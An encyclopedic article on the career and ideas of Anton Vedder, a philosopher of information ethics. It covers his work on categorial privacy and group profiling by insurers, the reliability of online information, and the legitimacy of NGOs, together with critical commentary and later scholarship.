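# Anton Vedder: career and work in information ethics, from Tilburg to KU Leuven

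## Career: from a Utrecht thesis to a professorship of IT law in Leuven

Anton Vedder is a philosopher who has spent most of his career in law faculties, first at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and then at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he became professor of IT law. His field is information ethics, which studies the moral questions raised by collecting, processing and spreading information. Much of his work involves what he calls categorial privacy, the idea that people may need protection against information about a group they belong to, even when nobody holds a file on them personally.

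That idea developed at the edge of European data protection law. In EU law, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name or a customer number that someone can trace back to the customer. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to pass a law with common rules on processing such data. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, and a stated purpose. It may collect only what that purpose requires, and people may see and correct the data it holds on them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, replaced the directive with a single text that binds organisations directly. It kept most of the principles, raised the fines, and made the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) responsible for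 showing that it complies.

Neither law applies to information that does not concern an identifiable person. In *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, Vedder (2018) argued that automated searches for patterns in large datasets can affect people in questionable ways even when they involve no information about identifiable people.

### Utrecht and Tilburg

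The earliest firm date in Vedder's career is 1995, when he took his doctorate at Utrecht University with the thesis *The Values of Freedom*. The catalogue entry lists the publisher, Aurelio Domus Artium in Utrecht, but has no summary of the argument. Vedder cited the thesis four years later in an article on data mining, so his early work on freedom may be linked to his later work on privacy, but the citation alone is not enough to establish how.

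In Tilburg he first worked at the Schoordijk Institute, the law faculty's institute for jurisprudence and comparative law. The project records do not include his arrival date, but by January 2000 he was involved in two research projects there that both ran until the end of 2004. Much of what he would say about law and technology nearly twenty years later was already in these projects.

Wibren van der Burg led the first, on the interconnectedness of law and ethics, with Vedder and Ernst Hirsch Ballin, a former Dutch minister of justice, as researchers. The project challenged legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on its sources (statutes, precedents, custom) and not on its moral merit. According to Tilburg University's project description, the line positivism draws between law and ethics is becoming "empirically indefensible", because anyone who applies the law on healthcare,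 equal treatment or privacy mixes moral arguments with legal ones. The researchers wanted to understand law and ethics as continuing practices of argument and action, in which ideals drive change. They were also interested in "communicative" approaches to legislation, which treat a statute less as coherent doctrine than as one stage in a conversation between citizens and government.

As an argument against positivism, this is weaker than it sounds. Positivism is a claim about validity, so a positivist can agree that judges constantly reason morally and still hold that a rule is valid because of its source. Observing lawyers at work cannot refute that claim. The observation does support a more modest point, which matters more for Vedder's career. Privacy law is full of open terms such as "fair" and "legitimate", and a lawyer who has to apply them will eventually need an ethical argument.

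Vedder led the second project himself, with four researchers. According to Tilburg University's *The Influence of Globalization on the Way Ethical Questions are Dealt with*, they studied whether national legal systems can still have their own policy on new technology when international bodies set many of the rules and a moral objection to a product may count as a barrier to trade. Their main hypothesis was that the current approach to legislation is "seriously inadequate" because it passively follows new developments and rests on too simple a view of neutral governments and market mechanisms. They looked for remedies in more open legal standards combined with self-regulation, in a different view of the moral status of private organisations, and in "a certain moral education" of those organisations.

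The plan was to test all this on recent developments in information technology, healthcare and agriculture. The hypothesis was so broad that it is hard to see which finding would have counted against it. The narrower studies done within the project were more productive. They covered information on the internet, the World Trade Organization's agreements, international non-governmental organisations, and data mining and group profiling. Vedder also coordinated a programme section on "Ethics and ICT" in the Dutch national research school for practical philosophy.

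Bart Custers, who carried out the data mining study, is now a professor of law and data science at Leiden. In his inaugural lecture there, he complained that people talk too little about the future they want (Leiden University, *Technology shouldn't shape our future; we should*, 2021).

By 2009 Vedder's affiliation had changed to the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), where the list of contributors in Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* also places Custers. TILT is a multidisciplinary research group that studies how technology interacts with social and normative practices. According to Tilburg University's *Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT)*, three questions connect its research: what the challenges for regulation are, how to regulate them, and who the actors are and should be.

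### The move to Leuven

The date of Vedder's move to Leuven is uncertain. The Flemish research register lists him as a member of KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) from 1 July 2014 (researchportal.be, *Anton Vedder*). But it gives the same date for two other members (researchportal.be, *Peggy Valcke* and *Niels Vandezande*), although it dates Vandezande's research project at the centre from October 2010. The centre is also much older than 2014, as it has held a conference for its thirtieth anniversary (University of Edinburgh, *Three Decades @ the Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law conference*). Most likely, 1 July 2014 is when the register began to list the centre in its present form.

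The date still helps narrow down when Vedder moved to Leuven. A researcher who joined later has his own starting date, October 2018 in researchportal.be's *Wim Vandevelde*. If the register treats everyone alike, Vedder was in Leuven by the middle of 2014 and moved there between 2009 and then. None of these records gives the day of his appointment. His inaugural lecture doesn't establish it either, since it appeared in 2019 and he had already signed himself professor of IT law in 2018.

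CiTiP is part of the law faculty. According to AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*, its more than 80 researchers study intellectual property and the legal and ethical aspects of information technology. The centre often serves as the law and ethics partner in large technical projects. In 2018 Vedder sat on its board and directed its master's programme in Brussels.

His current position is less clear. The register still listed him as a member of the centre in 2023, the year of the latest publications on his page. An undated profile, JUS's *Thomas Margoni*, names Margoni as director of the IP and IT law programme, so he has presumably succeeded Vedder in that post. Singapore Management University's *Jan De Bruyne* describes De Bruyne as head of CiTiP and professor of IT law. That title doesn't establish whether Vedder still holds his chair, because a faculty can have more than one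 professor of IT law.

### Teaching, supervision and projects

The Brussels programme began before Vedder's time there. LEFIS's *Advanced Master of Intellectual Property Rights* records that Frank Gotzen and Jos Dumortier promoted it as a joint venture between a centre for intellectual property rights in Brussels and ICRI, the Leuven institute from which CiTiP grew. It is a 60-credit advanced master's, mostly for students who already have a law degree. NVAO's *Master of Intellectual Property and ICT Law*, the entry in the Dutch-Flemish accreditation register, lists it as accredited until September 2030.

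EuroEducation's *Advanced Master of Intellectual Property & ICT Law* lists Vedder as director of the programme for 2020–21. Students attended evening lectures near Brussels Central Station, and about half came from abroad. The programme consisted of six compulsory courses with up to 80 students each, five electives and a thesis.

That year, the course on European privacy and data protection law became compulsory and gained a credit. A new elective on emerging technologies asked students to examine one topical technology, such as artificial intelligence, under both intellectual property law and IT law. Another elective, "Interdisciplinary Perspectives on ICT", allowed for perspectives beyond law. The published programme does not match lecturers to courses, so it is unclear which of them Vedder taught.

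Project records give indirect evidence of Vedder's doctoral supervision. The register lists 35 projects under his name, and researchportal.be describes several that share their titles with later book-length works. Two of these are Nadia Pocher's study of cryptocurrencies and money-laundering law and Laurens Naudts's study of equality and algorithmic decisions, which ran from December 2017 to January 2023. Both list Vedder alongside the researcher, which suggests he was a supervisor. Naudts was also his co-author on accountability for algorithms. Other projects cover mood-enhancing technology, cognitive enhancement for judges, and whether patients have a moral duty to share their health data. From 2019 to 2023 Vedder also took part in a joint European doctorate on law and the "Internet of Everything", the network that links devices, people and data.

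The rest of the list is mostly European project work on an odd mix of subjects. Of the 30 most recent projects, 16 had EU research funding, and eight of those concern health, including connected medical devices, data for lung cancer care and computer-simulated clinical trials. The others range from the protection of critical infrastructure to robots for insect farms, and researchportal.be includes one on "emotional body odours" as a means of promoting social interaction. The register does not list Vedder's role in each project. A law and ethics partner usually advises engineers and doctors on the rules and moral limits that apply to what they are building. Anyone who does this for years encounters many technologies, most of them at an early stage, and Vedder's inaugural lecture is about how lawyers and ethicists respond to them.

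Security was a recurring subject in these projects and led to *Security and Law* (2019), a volume on public security, cyber security and the security of critical infrastructure that Vedder edited with his Leuven colleagues Jessica Schroers and Charlotte Ducuing. The book and its chapters are listed on researchportal.be. His own chapter, "Safety, security and ethics", comes directly after the editors' introduction. Dutch uses one word, *veiligheid*, for both safety and security, whereas English tends to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate attack.

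### The inaugural lecture

In the lecture, *Technologische vernieuwing en vernieuwing van ethiek en recht* ("Technological innovation and the renewal of ethics and law", 2019), Vedder asks why lawyers' and ethicists' answers to the ethical and legal questions that particular technologies raise so often fall short. He declines at the outset to answer those questions himself. He blames these failings on three tendencies that impede what he calls an "open and future-oriented attitude".

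One is to look at the technology rather than the practices and routines it changes. For example, a lawyer who concentrates on the software behind an electronic patient file will ask whether it is secure, but the file also lets more people read what a doctor writes, and the doctor may write differently because of it. Another is the professional conservatism of people in law and ethics, who prefer the concepts they already have. Finally, Vedder sees a negative approach to technology that he considers inherent to European culture.

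In 2000 Vedder's Tilburg project had already blamed legislation for trailing passively behind technology. In the lecture, he shifts part of the blame from institutions to the habits of the people who work in them. The philosopher Esther Keymolen took a similar view in her own inaugural address in 2024, objecting that regulation often focuses on the technology and not on the human who interacts with it, according to Tilburg University's *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*. Her remedy starts from people's unpredictability, while Vedder's starts from their routines. She gave the address at his old university, so a shared school of thought may partly explain their agreement.

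In the year of his own lecture, Vedder also contributed the eight-page *Mind the gap* (2019) to CiTiP's anniversary volume. According to its subtitle, it offers advice on "managing the expectations" of legal scholars who turn to ethics where the law has no answer yet. This points to a limit on the old Tilburg programme, since lawyers may need ethics but should not expect it to work like a statute.

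Product liability is a fair test of the lecture's diagnosis against a real rule. Under a 1985 EU directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim cannot prove fault. The directive defined products as movable goods and electricity. In Leiden University's *How can we adapt our laws to new technology?* (2023), Tycho de Graaf, professor of technology and civil law at Leiden, compares a bug that makes a smart television explode and injure its owner with an online word processor that destroys someone's digital diary. He explains that liability depends in part on the question "can I hold it?" The television's manufacturer is liable because the owner can hold a television, but a claim against the word processor's maker is harder because nobody can hold online software.

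Vedder's first tendency fits this well. The diarist loses the same diary whether the program came on a disc or runs on a distant server, yet the test depends on how the program is supplied rather than on the practice of keeping a diary. But the two mishaps also differ in the kind of harm. The old directive covered injury and damage to property, and a lost file would have been hard to count as either even if the program had come in a box. Part of the gap was a decision about which losses deserve compensation, which has little to do with a fixation on technology.

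The evidence on conservatism is mixed. The EU was slow to adopt a new directive, which counts software as a product however the supplier delivers it and treats the loss of private data as damage. It adopted the directive in 2024, and the rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, more than forty years after the original. Yet lawyers like De Graaf were among those who wanted simpler rules, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the delay came from a conservative profession or an ordinary legislative backlog. Some of the caution is also justified, because companies and insurers need stable definitions.

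The case does not support the claim about European negativity. The EU extended an existing protection to software and exempted non-commercial free and open-source software, expressly to avoid hampering innovation. A single rule could hardly establish a trait of European culture anyway. To do that, Vedder would need to compare how lawyers and ethicists in Europe and elsewhere respond to the same technologies.

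## Group profiles and categorial privacy, 1997–2001

Vedder's idea of categorial privacy came out of the Dutch government's partial privatisation of social health insurance in the 1990s. This insurance covered about 60% of the population, and in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy* (1997) Vedder looked at what the insurers could do with their files.

Until then, premiums had depended on income and had gone up each year to cover any rise in costs. To make the system more efficient, the government made the insurers bear part of the financial risk and let them compete. The insurers could also found or join private companies that sold supplementary health, life and disability insurance. The social insurer and the private company were formally separate organisations under different legal regimes, but they largely shared their directors and staff and presented themselves to the public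 as one firm.

Such a firm already had records of its members' addresses, children, incomes and employers, and of the medical care they had received. Privacy law barred it from using these records for marketing as long as they identified anyone. But its staff could combine the files, strip out the names and produce a group profile, a set of properties attributed to a category of people, such as the residents of one postcode. Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, was making this easier. Vedder lists four uses for the profiles:

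- fitting the insured care to members' expected needs and setting a balanced premium
- selecting customers indirectly, for instance by mailing attractive offers to "the residents of this street" if the street has good health prospects
- refusing applicants outright, without giving a reason, because their postcode has a poor health profile
- selling the profiles to other insurers, employers, research institutes or commercial medical services

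Vedder's case is partly a forecast. The insurers had the data and a commercial motive, but as far as he knew, none had yet sold a profile or refused anyone because of one. He doesn't show that anyone had lost cover because of a postcode. Dutch law limited the possible damage, because insurers had to accept every applicant for an elementary health policy, though not for supplementary, life or disability insurance.

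### What is true of a group and what is true of its members

In *Het einde van de individualiteit?* ("The end of individuality?", 1998), Vedder compares a group profile to a sentence in which the group is the subject and the property attributed to it is the predicate. A property is distributive if it is true of every member individually. If every employee of a supermarket received a bonus of 250 guilders last year, that remains true of each of them after they leave the job. A non-distributive property, such as an above-average risk of lung disease among the staff, is true of the group, and of its members only as members. Words such as "on average" or "relatively many" usually indicate a non-distributive property.

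Vedder later illustrated the difference with the example of Mary, who owns a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. If people who own both have a high average risk of a fatal disease, Mary is at high risk as a member of that group, even though she may be the healthiest person in the world. She may stop being at high risk if she sells the car.

Suppose that 1,000 adults live in a postcode and 10% of them use sedatives, a higher rate than elsewhere. An insurer takes sedative use as a sign of future claims and refuses everyone who lives there. Although the 10% figure is correct, the insurer turns away 900 people for a trait they don't have, along with the 100 who do use sedatives.

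The insurer could object that it never said the 900 use sedatives. It only expects higher average claims from the postcode, and all insurance works with averages. Even a medical examination relies on them, since a doctor who finds high blood pressure has placed the applicant in a group with a higher risk of stroke. This objection is serious, and it makes Vedder's contrast between individual and group characteristics a matter of degree. There is still a difference, because the doctor measures the applicant's own blood pressure, while the insurer relies on the neighbours' prescriptions.

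Vedder considered the related objection that group profiling was not new. Dutch insurers had long based some premiums on burglary and theft rates in regions of three or four provinces, and nobody had minded. He replied that profiles had become much easier to make, covered more kinds of data and smaller groups, and were more accurate. Greater accuracy is an odd reason for concern, because a more accurate profile should misjudge fewer people. His point about concealment is better. If data mining revealed a link between health and car ownership, a life insurer could ask applicants what type of car they drive, and few would guess that the question was about their health.

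He also expected profiling to produce more losers than winners, because insurers often follow a first selection with an individual check. The first selection excludes healthy people from unhealthy postcodes, and the check may then exclude sick people from healthy ones.

### Why existing ideas of privacy do not fit

The rights in the 1995 directive covered only data about identifiable people. Once the insurer had merged the data into a statistic about a postcode, no resident had a record to inspect, so it was hard to say that the insurer had invaded the residents' privacy. Vedder found that philosophical theories of privacy also rested on the assumption that the information remains about a particular person.

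The gap is narrower than Vedder suggested in 1997. In 2018 he accepted that a group profile counts as personal data once someone applies it to an identifiable person, for example when an insurer uses it to refuse a named applicant. The remaining gap covers the making of the profile and uses such as a mailing to a whole street.

Another option, "collective privacy", is to give the right to the group. Vedder rejects it because collective rights normally belong to groups that are organised or at least have representatives. The people in a profile mostly do not know that they form a group, and they have no special loyalty to one another and no way to make decisions together.

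He therefore proposed adding the term "categorial privacy" for information that meets two conditions. First, the information originally comes from the personal sphere of individuals but, after statistical processing, identifies only a group. Second, disclosing it once it is attached to that group is likely to harm the members in the same way as it would harm an individual whom it identified. Despite its name, categorial privacy is meant to protect individuals. Vedder thought that the values behind ordinary privacy, such as people's control over how they present themselves, gave equal reason to oppose this kind of harm.

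The definition was too narrow because it covered only disclosure, which left out an insurer that keeps a profile to itself and uses it to refuse people. A year later Vedder wrote instead of producing and using information. The definition also required the information to have a personal origin, which is too strict by his own later standard, since his concern in 2018 extended to data that are not about human beings.

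Vedder argues that consent, the usual way to make an intrusion acceptable, cannot work here. The group cannot give it, and an individual who refuses does not stop the profile. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents in the constructed example keep their data out. If five of them use sedatives, the insurer finds 95 users among the remaining 950, which is still 10%. If 30 of them do, it finds 70 users, or about 7.4%. The second profile is less accurate, but the insurer can still apply it to all 1,000 residents, including the 50 who refused.

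This is the strongest argument in the paper. Economists would call the effect an externality, a consequence of one person's choice that falls on others. Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance*, argues that the case for individual privacy protections and the case for collective control of data differ because of such "data externalities". Vedder recognised in 1998 that the argument has a limit. An individual is fairly powerless only as long as most of the group goes along with the profiling. If nearly everyone refused, the insurer would have too little data to work with.

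### The reply to Milton Friedman

Because neither privacy law nor consent restrained the insurer, Vedder turned to the insurer's own responsibility. The economist Milton Friedman had argued in 1970 that a company's only responsibility to society is to make a profit by selling goods and services within the law and ethical custom. He thought executives had neither the democratic mandate nor the expertise to do more. A common reply is that companies have to do more because customers will punish them if they ignore the public's moral views.

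Vedder thinks both positions fail for group profiles. Friedman's rule gives an insurer no guidance, since law and custom do not address the matter. Public pressure does not help either, because the public cannot see the practice. A rejected applicant notices the refusal but cannot trace it to a postcode. Only people inside the organisation have an overview of what it does, so they have to examine its possible effects on society and be as open about them as they can.

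This argument is a stronger case against relying on customers than for relying on companies. An insurer that profits from a profile has little reason to look for problems with it. Vedder saw this difficulty but offered only the start of an answer, which was that people would have to stop thinking of profit and survival as the only aims of business. In 1998 he added that the public and the legislature must take part in the evaluation. Openness would also restore some of the pressure he found missing, since customers can object to a practice once they know about it. A legal duty to disclose profiling might therefore achieve much of what he hoped executives' moral sensitivity would.

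### "Deindividualization" and the move beyond privacy

Vedder soon applied the idea beyond insurance. Tilburg University lists him as a speaker in connection with a May 1998 seminar on categorial privacy, profiling and data mining. *Knowledge Discovery in Databases and De-Individualization*, a paper for a December 1998 computer ethics conference in London, introduced the concept to an international audience.

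The best-known version is Vedder's *KDD* (1999), short for "knowledge discovery in databases", an older name for data mining. In it, Vedder spells categorial privacy as "categorical privacy" and uses "deindividualization" for the tendency to judge and treat people by group characteristics instead of their own characteristics and merits. He warns that data mining could eventually undermine the individualism of mainstream moral thought. He also suggests questioning the dominance of privacy in debates on information technology and bringing in other principles.

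Vedder had already worked out some of these principles in the 1998 Dutch article. He separated the "material" consequences of profiling, such as the loss of insurance, credit or a job, from the "immaterial" ones, such as stigma and a loss of control over how one appears to others. He wanted a broader concept of privacy to address the immaterial consequences, though he was not particularly attached to the word "categorial". He treated the material ones as a matter of social justice, asking which provisions every citizen should be able to obtain and whether it is acceptable to exclude people in advance because of a trait they do not have. One possible answer was to ban insurers from selecting people by risk profile, and a more radical one was to give up selection by health altogether.

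The turn to social justice addresses a problem that the complaint about deindividualization creates, which is that treating people more individually can mean less privacy. Suppose the insurer in the constructed example drops the postcode profile and asks every applicant about sedatives. It now treats the 900 as individuals, but it has collected medical information from everyone who applies, and the 100 sedative users still have no cover. Giving up selection by health avoids both the profile and the questionnaire, although healthier customers would then pay part of the cost through their premiums.

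Van Wel and Royakkers (2004), in *Ethical issues in web data mining*, applied the idea of deindividualization to data from the internet. They quote Vedder's remark from 2000 that privacy is "a servant of many master values". They also report an objection by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who feared that categorical privacy would lead to a new privacy category for every new technology. Vedder's definition is not tied to any particular technology, so the objection does not quite apply. Tavani's prediction was still fairly good, since later authors have proposed "group privacy", "inferential privacy" and "predictive privacy".

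### Can a group have a right to privacy?

Vedder had dismissed the idea of privacy rights for groups in a paragraph, but later scholars returned to it. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collected work by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, most of whom thought that a focus on individuals and personal data was too narrow. Two of the three editors worked at Vedder's former institute in Tilburg. The editors distinguish "their" privacy, which belongs to the members of a group, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as such.

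Categorial privacy is a form of "their" privacy, meaning that it belongs to the members of a group rather than to the group itself. The members suffer the harm only because someone has put them in the group. Taylor and her co-editors share Vedder's view that such groups do not exist until someone picks them out. Someone interested in children and someone interested in pensioners would pick out different groups on the same bus. Vedder counted this arbitrariness, and the members' ignorance of it, against group rights. Taylor and her co-editors conclude instead that a group can have a right to its privacy even if its members do not know that anyone has profiled it.

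Mühlhoff, in *Predictive privacy* (2023), cites Vedder and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt among those who had already called for new approaches to data protection. Mittelstadt argued for group-held rights in 2017. He agrees with Vedder that the groups an algorithm creates have no common purpose and cannot act, but he denies that this disqualifies them from holding rights, since a group may have interests that others ought to respect and someone else can act for it. In an American class action, for instance, the owners of a car with faulty safety harnesses become a group only because somebody sues on their behalf.

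The comparison with the car owners answers Vedder's point about organisation, but it is less clear that a profiled group has an interest of its own to represent. The car owners all want compensation for the same fault. In the postcode example, the 900 would gain from individual checks and the 100 would not, so anyone representing the postcode would have to choose between them. This is a good reason to keep Vedder's focus on individuals. Mittelstadt himself allows that, if these groups cannot hold rights, protection could rest on individuals' rights or on duties for those who process the data, which would bring him close to Vedder.

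### Predictions about individuals

Mühlhoff starts from the prediction rather than the group. For example, a company can train a model on the "likes" of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation, then use it to estimate the orientation of users who have never disclosed it. Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

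Like Vedder, Mühlhoff argues that anonymised data can harm people outside the dataset, and that those who consent are in effect deciding for others. But for Mühlhoff, even a correct prediction can violate predictive privacy. Vedder's complaint about unfairness is most persuasive for the 900 residents who do not use sedatives, while Mühlhoff's objection applies just as well to the 100 who do, because they never told the insurer either. This improves on Vedder's account by removing the suggestion that a sufficiently accurate profile would be harmless.

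Mühlhoff also wants to regulate at an earlier stage, by extending purpose limitation to anonymised data and trained models. Under this rule, an organisation may use data only for stated purposes. In 1998 Vedder had considered stopping the production of certain profiles as a last resort, which he compared to banning the manufacture of axes as well as attacks with them. He doubted that anyone could hold profiling back and preferred to debate its uses. Mühlhoff's plan would need a list of permitted purposes, such as health research, and agreeing on that list would involve much the same debate about uses.

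### Anonymised data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who measure the risks of anonymised data still disagree about whether it can violate the privacy of people who are not in it. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) treats it as "self-evident" that it cannot. On that view, the 50 residents who kept their data out would have no privacy complaint. This is a defensible reading of the EU definition of personal data, but as a claim about privacy in general it assumes that only identification matters, which Vedder disputes.

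*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a more cautious view. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate a real dataset. Of 13 experts, 11 agreed that the relevant privacy measure should cover only people in the original data, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". The panel was small and its question technical, but its answer is close to Vedder's 1999 suggestion that principles other than privacy should address part of the problem. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) treats more of the problem as a matter of privacy. It counts inferences by predictive algorithms as privacy harms, and notes that greater confidence that an individual or a group has some trait may be enough to cause harm.

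*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the belief that enough data can reveal any sensitive trait from almost any other information. If that were true, categorial privacy would be hard to apply, because it relies on a conventional distinction between delicate information and the rest. The paper also criticises trusting correlations without asking why they should hold. Vedder's imagined link between cars and health might well fail that test, but this would not help the applicants if the insurer still believed in the link.

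European regulators face a similar problem with search data that a search company must share under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) argues that an assessment should consider both whether someone can find a particular person's record and whether the data reveal more about identifiable people than population-level information would. This goes further than checking for names, but it takes population-level patterns as the baseline. The rate of sedative use in a postcode is such a pattern, so a dataset could pass the assessment and still give an insurer the figure it needs to refuse all 1,000 residents.

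## Online information, NGOs and responsibility for technology, 2001–2015

After his insurance case, in which people were disadvantaged by information they could not see, Vedder studied information that people look up themselves but cannot judge. This work was part of his globalisation project in Tilburg, as was a study of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

An early result was Vedder's *Ethics and the Internet* (2001), a collection of twelve essays by philosophers and lawyers. Its aim was to anticipate the moral problems of a medium that was global, easy to enter and hard to control, and to propose norms for dealing with them. Vedder, Custers, Peter Blok and Roland Pierik, four of the project's five researchers, wrote for it. The American contributors included Julie Cohen of Georgetown's law school and the philosophers Peter Levine and Robert Wachbroit of the University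 of Maryland. De Laat, one of the Dutch contributors from outside Tilburg, wrote on whether open source software has a "Mertonian ethos", named after the sociologist Robert Merton, who described scientists as people who share their findings.

The book opens with Vedder's ten-page chapter on the general ethics of the internet, *The Internet: moral benefits, drawbacks and innovations* (2001). His later work builds more on another of his chapters, on misinformation.

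### How readers judge what they find

Vedder's chapter *Misinformation Through the Internet* (2001) covers information that people publish for others to act on, which excludes music, private e-mail and online shopping. He concedes that older media misled people too, but he worries about the internet's scale and the loss of the signs readers usually use to decide whom to believe.

Vedder distinguishes two ways of judging the reliability of information. Content criteria concern the information itself, such as whether it is consistent and fits the evidence, while pedigree criteria concern the standing of the source or of the intermediary who passes it on. In 2001 he called them "primary" and "secondary" criteria. The later names come from *Reliability of information on the internet* (Vedder and Wachbroit, 2003).

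Suppose a man with high blood pressure reads online that a herbal extract can replace his tablets. To apply content criteria, he would have to know whether anyone had compared the extract with the tablets in a proper trial, and whether other trials had similar results. He does not know this, so he asks who is making the claim. If he had found it in a hospital leaflet or a medical textbook, the hospital or the publisher would have vouched for it. Vedder uses the term "credibility-conferring systems" for the arrangements behind such trust. They include formal recognition, as when a state recognises a university, as well as reputations and habits that nobody designed.

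These signs are often missing online. The page may have no named author, and no librarian or publisher has selected it. If it names an institute abroad, the man may not know how that country recognises doctors, or he may know but not accept its way of doing so. Experts have a similar problem, because they also rely on pedigree for much of what they read.

The man may believe a bad page or dismiss a good one. He may also find a sound guideline written for cardiologists and take a dose meant for a different kind of patient. In that case the information is reliable but he cannot use it properly, so Vedder and Wachbroit separate reliability from accessibility and usability. This improved on the 2001 chapter, which had borrowed a list of quality criteria that counted accessibility, and even usefulness to the reader, as part of reliability.

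In *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?*, Vedder and Custers (2009) conclude that many problems with online information arise because readers misjudge or overlook its reliability, rather than because the information is bad. They refer to earlier research but give no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens. The distinction still matters, because deleting every false page would not help a patient who dismisses an accurate one. Readers are not necessarily to blame for such mistakes, since they can hardly recognize reliable information if nobody has provided signs of its reliability.

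One of Vedder's remedies was for schools and others to train readers to keep some distance from what they find, but caution does not teach a lay reader to assess a drug trial. The other was to help readers judge online sources by their pedigree. This requires someone to make signs of a source's background visible, create or identify institutions that give those signs meaning, and win acceptance for them. Vedder suggested that post offices, notaries or accountants might act as trusted third parties. He also mentioned the Dutch public broadcasters, each with its own religious, cultural or political identity, some of which had started offering internet access through a portal of links they had approved.

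Each remedy has drawbacks. Restricting anonymous publication would help readers but harm privacy and free speech, and training people to be critical can become paternalistic. A worldwide label would also need the trust of people who disagree about which authorities deserve it. A patient who distrusts mainstream medicine may take a health ministry's seal as a warning. Vedder saw this as a matter of effectiveness as well as tolerance, because people will reject a system that clashes with their deepest convictions.

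Vedder left the law aside. His Tilburg colleagues Schellekens and Prins considered it in *Unreliable information on the internet* (2006) and concluded that liability law is an inadequate remedy. This is plausible in the blood pressure example, where the patient might not be able to find out whom to sue.

*Credibility on the internet* challenges the emphasis on pedigree more directly. It reports that users are moving away from relying on authority, which means leaving the judgement to someone else. Readers who compare several pages and look for agreement may need fewer official seals than Vedder expected. But pages that agree may all have copied the same mistake, and a layperson cannot easily tell. Adams and Berg (2004), in *The nature of the Net*, compared online health information with the history of the book to examine how reliability comes about in each medium. The comparison suits Vedder's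 argument rather well because it treats trust in a medium as something people have to build.

By 2009 it had become harder to judge online information by signs of its pedigree. Vedder and Custers discuss phishing, in which criminals send exact copies of a bank's messages to obtain passwords. Customers who check these copies for signs of pedigree find them and are deceived. Vedder and Custers therefore call for ways to identify and authenticate sources, in addition to new systems for conferring credibility. Authentication can prove that a message comes from a certain herbalist, but it does not give the patient a reason to believe what herbalists say.

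### What entitles an NGO to influence policy

If no government can vouch for websites all over the world, private organisations may have to do it. In a paper for a 2004 conference in Ljubljana, published in Societas Ethica's *Pluralism in Europe?*, Vedder described something similar happening in many areas of international policy. When legislators cannot keep up with technology or are constrained by trade rules, companies, NGOs and groups of citizens draw up codes of conduct and agreements, which Vedder calls "informal regulation".

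He had already linked NGOs to his work on the internet in a short conference paper, *Internet NGOs* (2003). The main result was *NGO involvement in international governance and policy* (2007), a book with six colleagues, including Collingwood, on what entitles unelected organisations to take part in making policy. Levine, an unpaid member of the team, summarised its worries in a blog post, *legitimacy of NGOs*: nobody elects NGOs, they answer to foreign funders and not to local people, and they usually promote a single cause, which makes them bad at weighing it against others.

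The team planned to begin by asking NGO leaders how they defined their own legitimacy. In the finished book, *Perceptions of the legitimacy of international NGO's* (Collingwood and Logister, 2007) examined how people perceive that legitimacy, and *What Makes an NGO "Legitimate" in the Eyes of States?* (Kamminga, 2007) considered it from the viewpoint of governments. Such research can establish whether an NGO is trusted, but not whether it deserves to be. Vedder took up the second question in the closing chapter, *Towards a defensible conceptualization of the legitimacy of NGOs* (2007), having worked out his own conception of legitimacy in the 2004 paper.

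Vedder first addresses the objection that NGOs are private bodies and so need no mandate to speak their mind or organise a boycott. He replies that even private persons must answer for what they do, and more so as their effects on others grow. NGOs have taken on roles that governments used to fill, which gives them more power and a greater need to justify how they use it. He does not conclude that NGOs should do less.

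He also refuses to trust NGOs more than multinationals merely because their aims are better. Many NGOs have commercial activities and business plans. He cites a 2004 evaluation of nine human rights NGOs for the Dutch foreign ministry, which found that they did very well on six points out of seven. The exception was "relevance", meaning how effectively they achieved their aims, because not all of them could show direct evidence of impact. The evaluation is weak support for his case, because the evaluators attributed the lack of evidence mainly to the many causes that affect human rights, and an organisation can be ineffective without being illegitimate.

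Vedder takes three sources of legitimacy from political theory about states:

- conformity to rules (the legal aspect)
- justification by shared beliefs about moral norms and values (the moral aspect)
- the consent of everyone involved or affected (the sociological aspect)

He further separates "overall" legitimacy, which belongs to an organisation and its activities as a whole, from the "occasional" legitimacy of a particular action.

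An environmental group in Brussels might be properly registered, break no law and pursue an aim that many people share, protecting fish stocks. If it persuaded European supermarkets to stop buying fish from an overfished coast, the fishing villages would lose their income without anyone having asked the villagers. The group may be legitimate overall even if this boycott is not. It is also unclear whose consent should count, because the donors, shoppers and villagers are all involved in some way.

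A government can defend its legitimacy by pointing to elections, a parliament and courts. Vedder argues that rules and consent can legitimise a state because citizens already trust the institutions that apply them. Such institutions hardly exist internationally, though he sees a possible beginning in the United Nations' accreditation of NGOs. For now, an NGO's legitimacy has to depend largely on the moral aspect, meaning whether its activities conform to values that people everywhere could share. Shared values would still be needed if institutions improved, because people would have to agree that holding organisations to account matters.

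Vedder calls this a practical moral need for universalism. He admits that such a need amounts to little more than desirability, so he has not proved that universal values exist. By his modest test, every rational person should be able to recognise a universal value as defensible in principle, even if she does not hold it herself.

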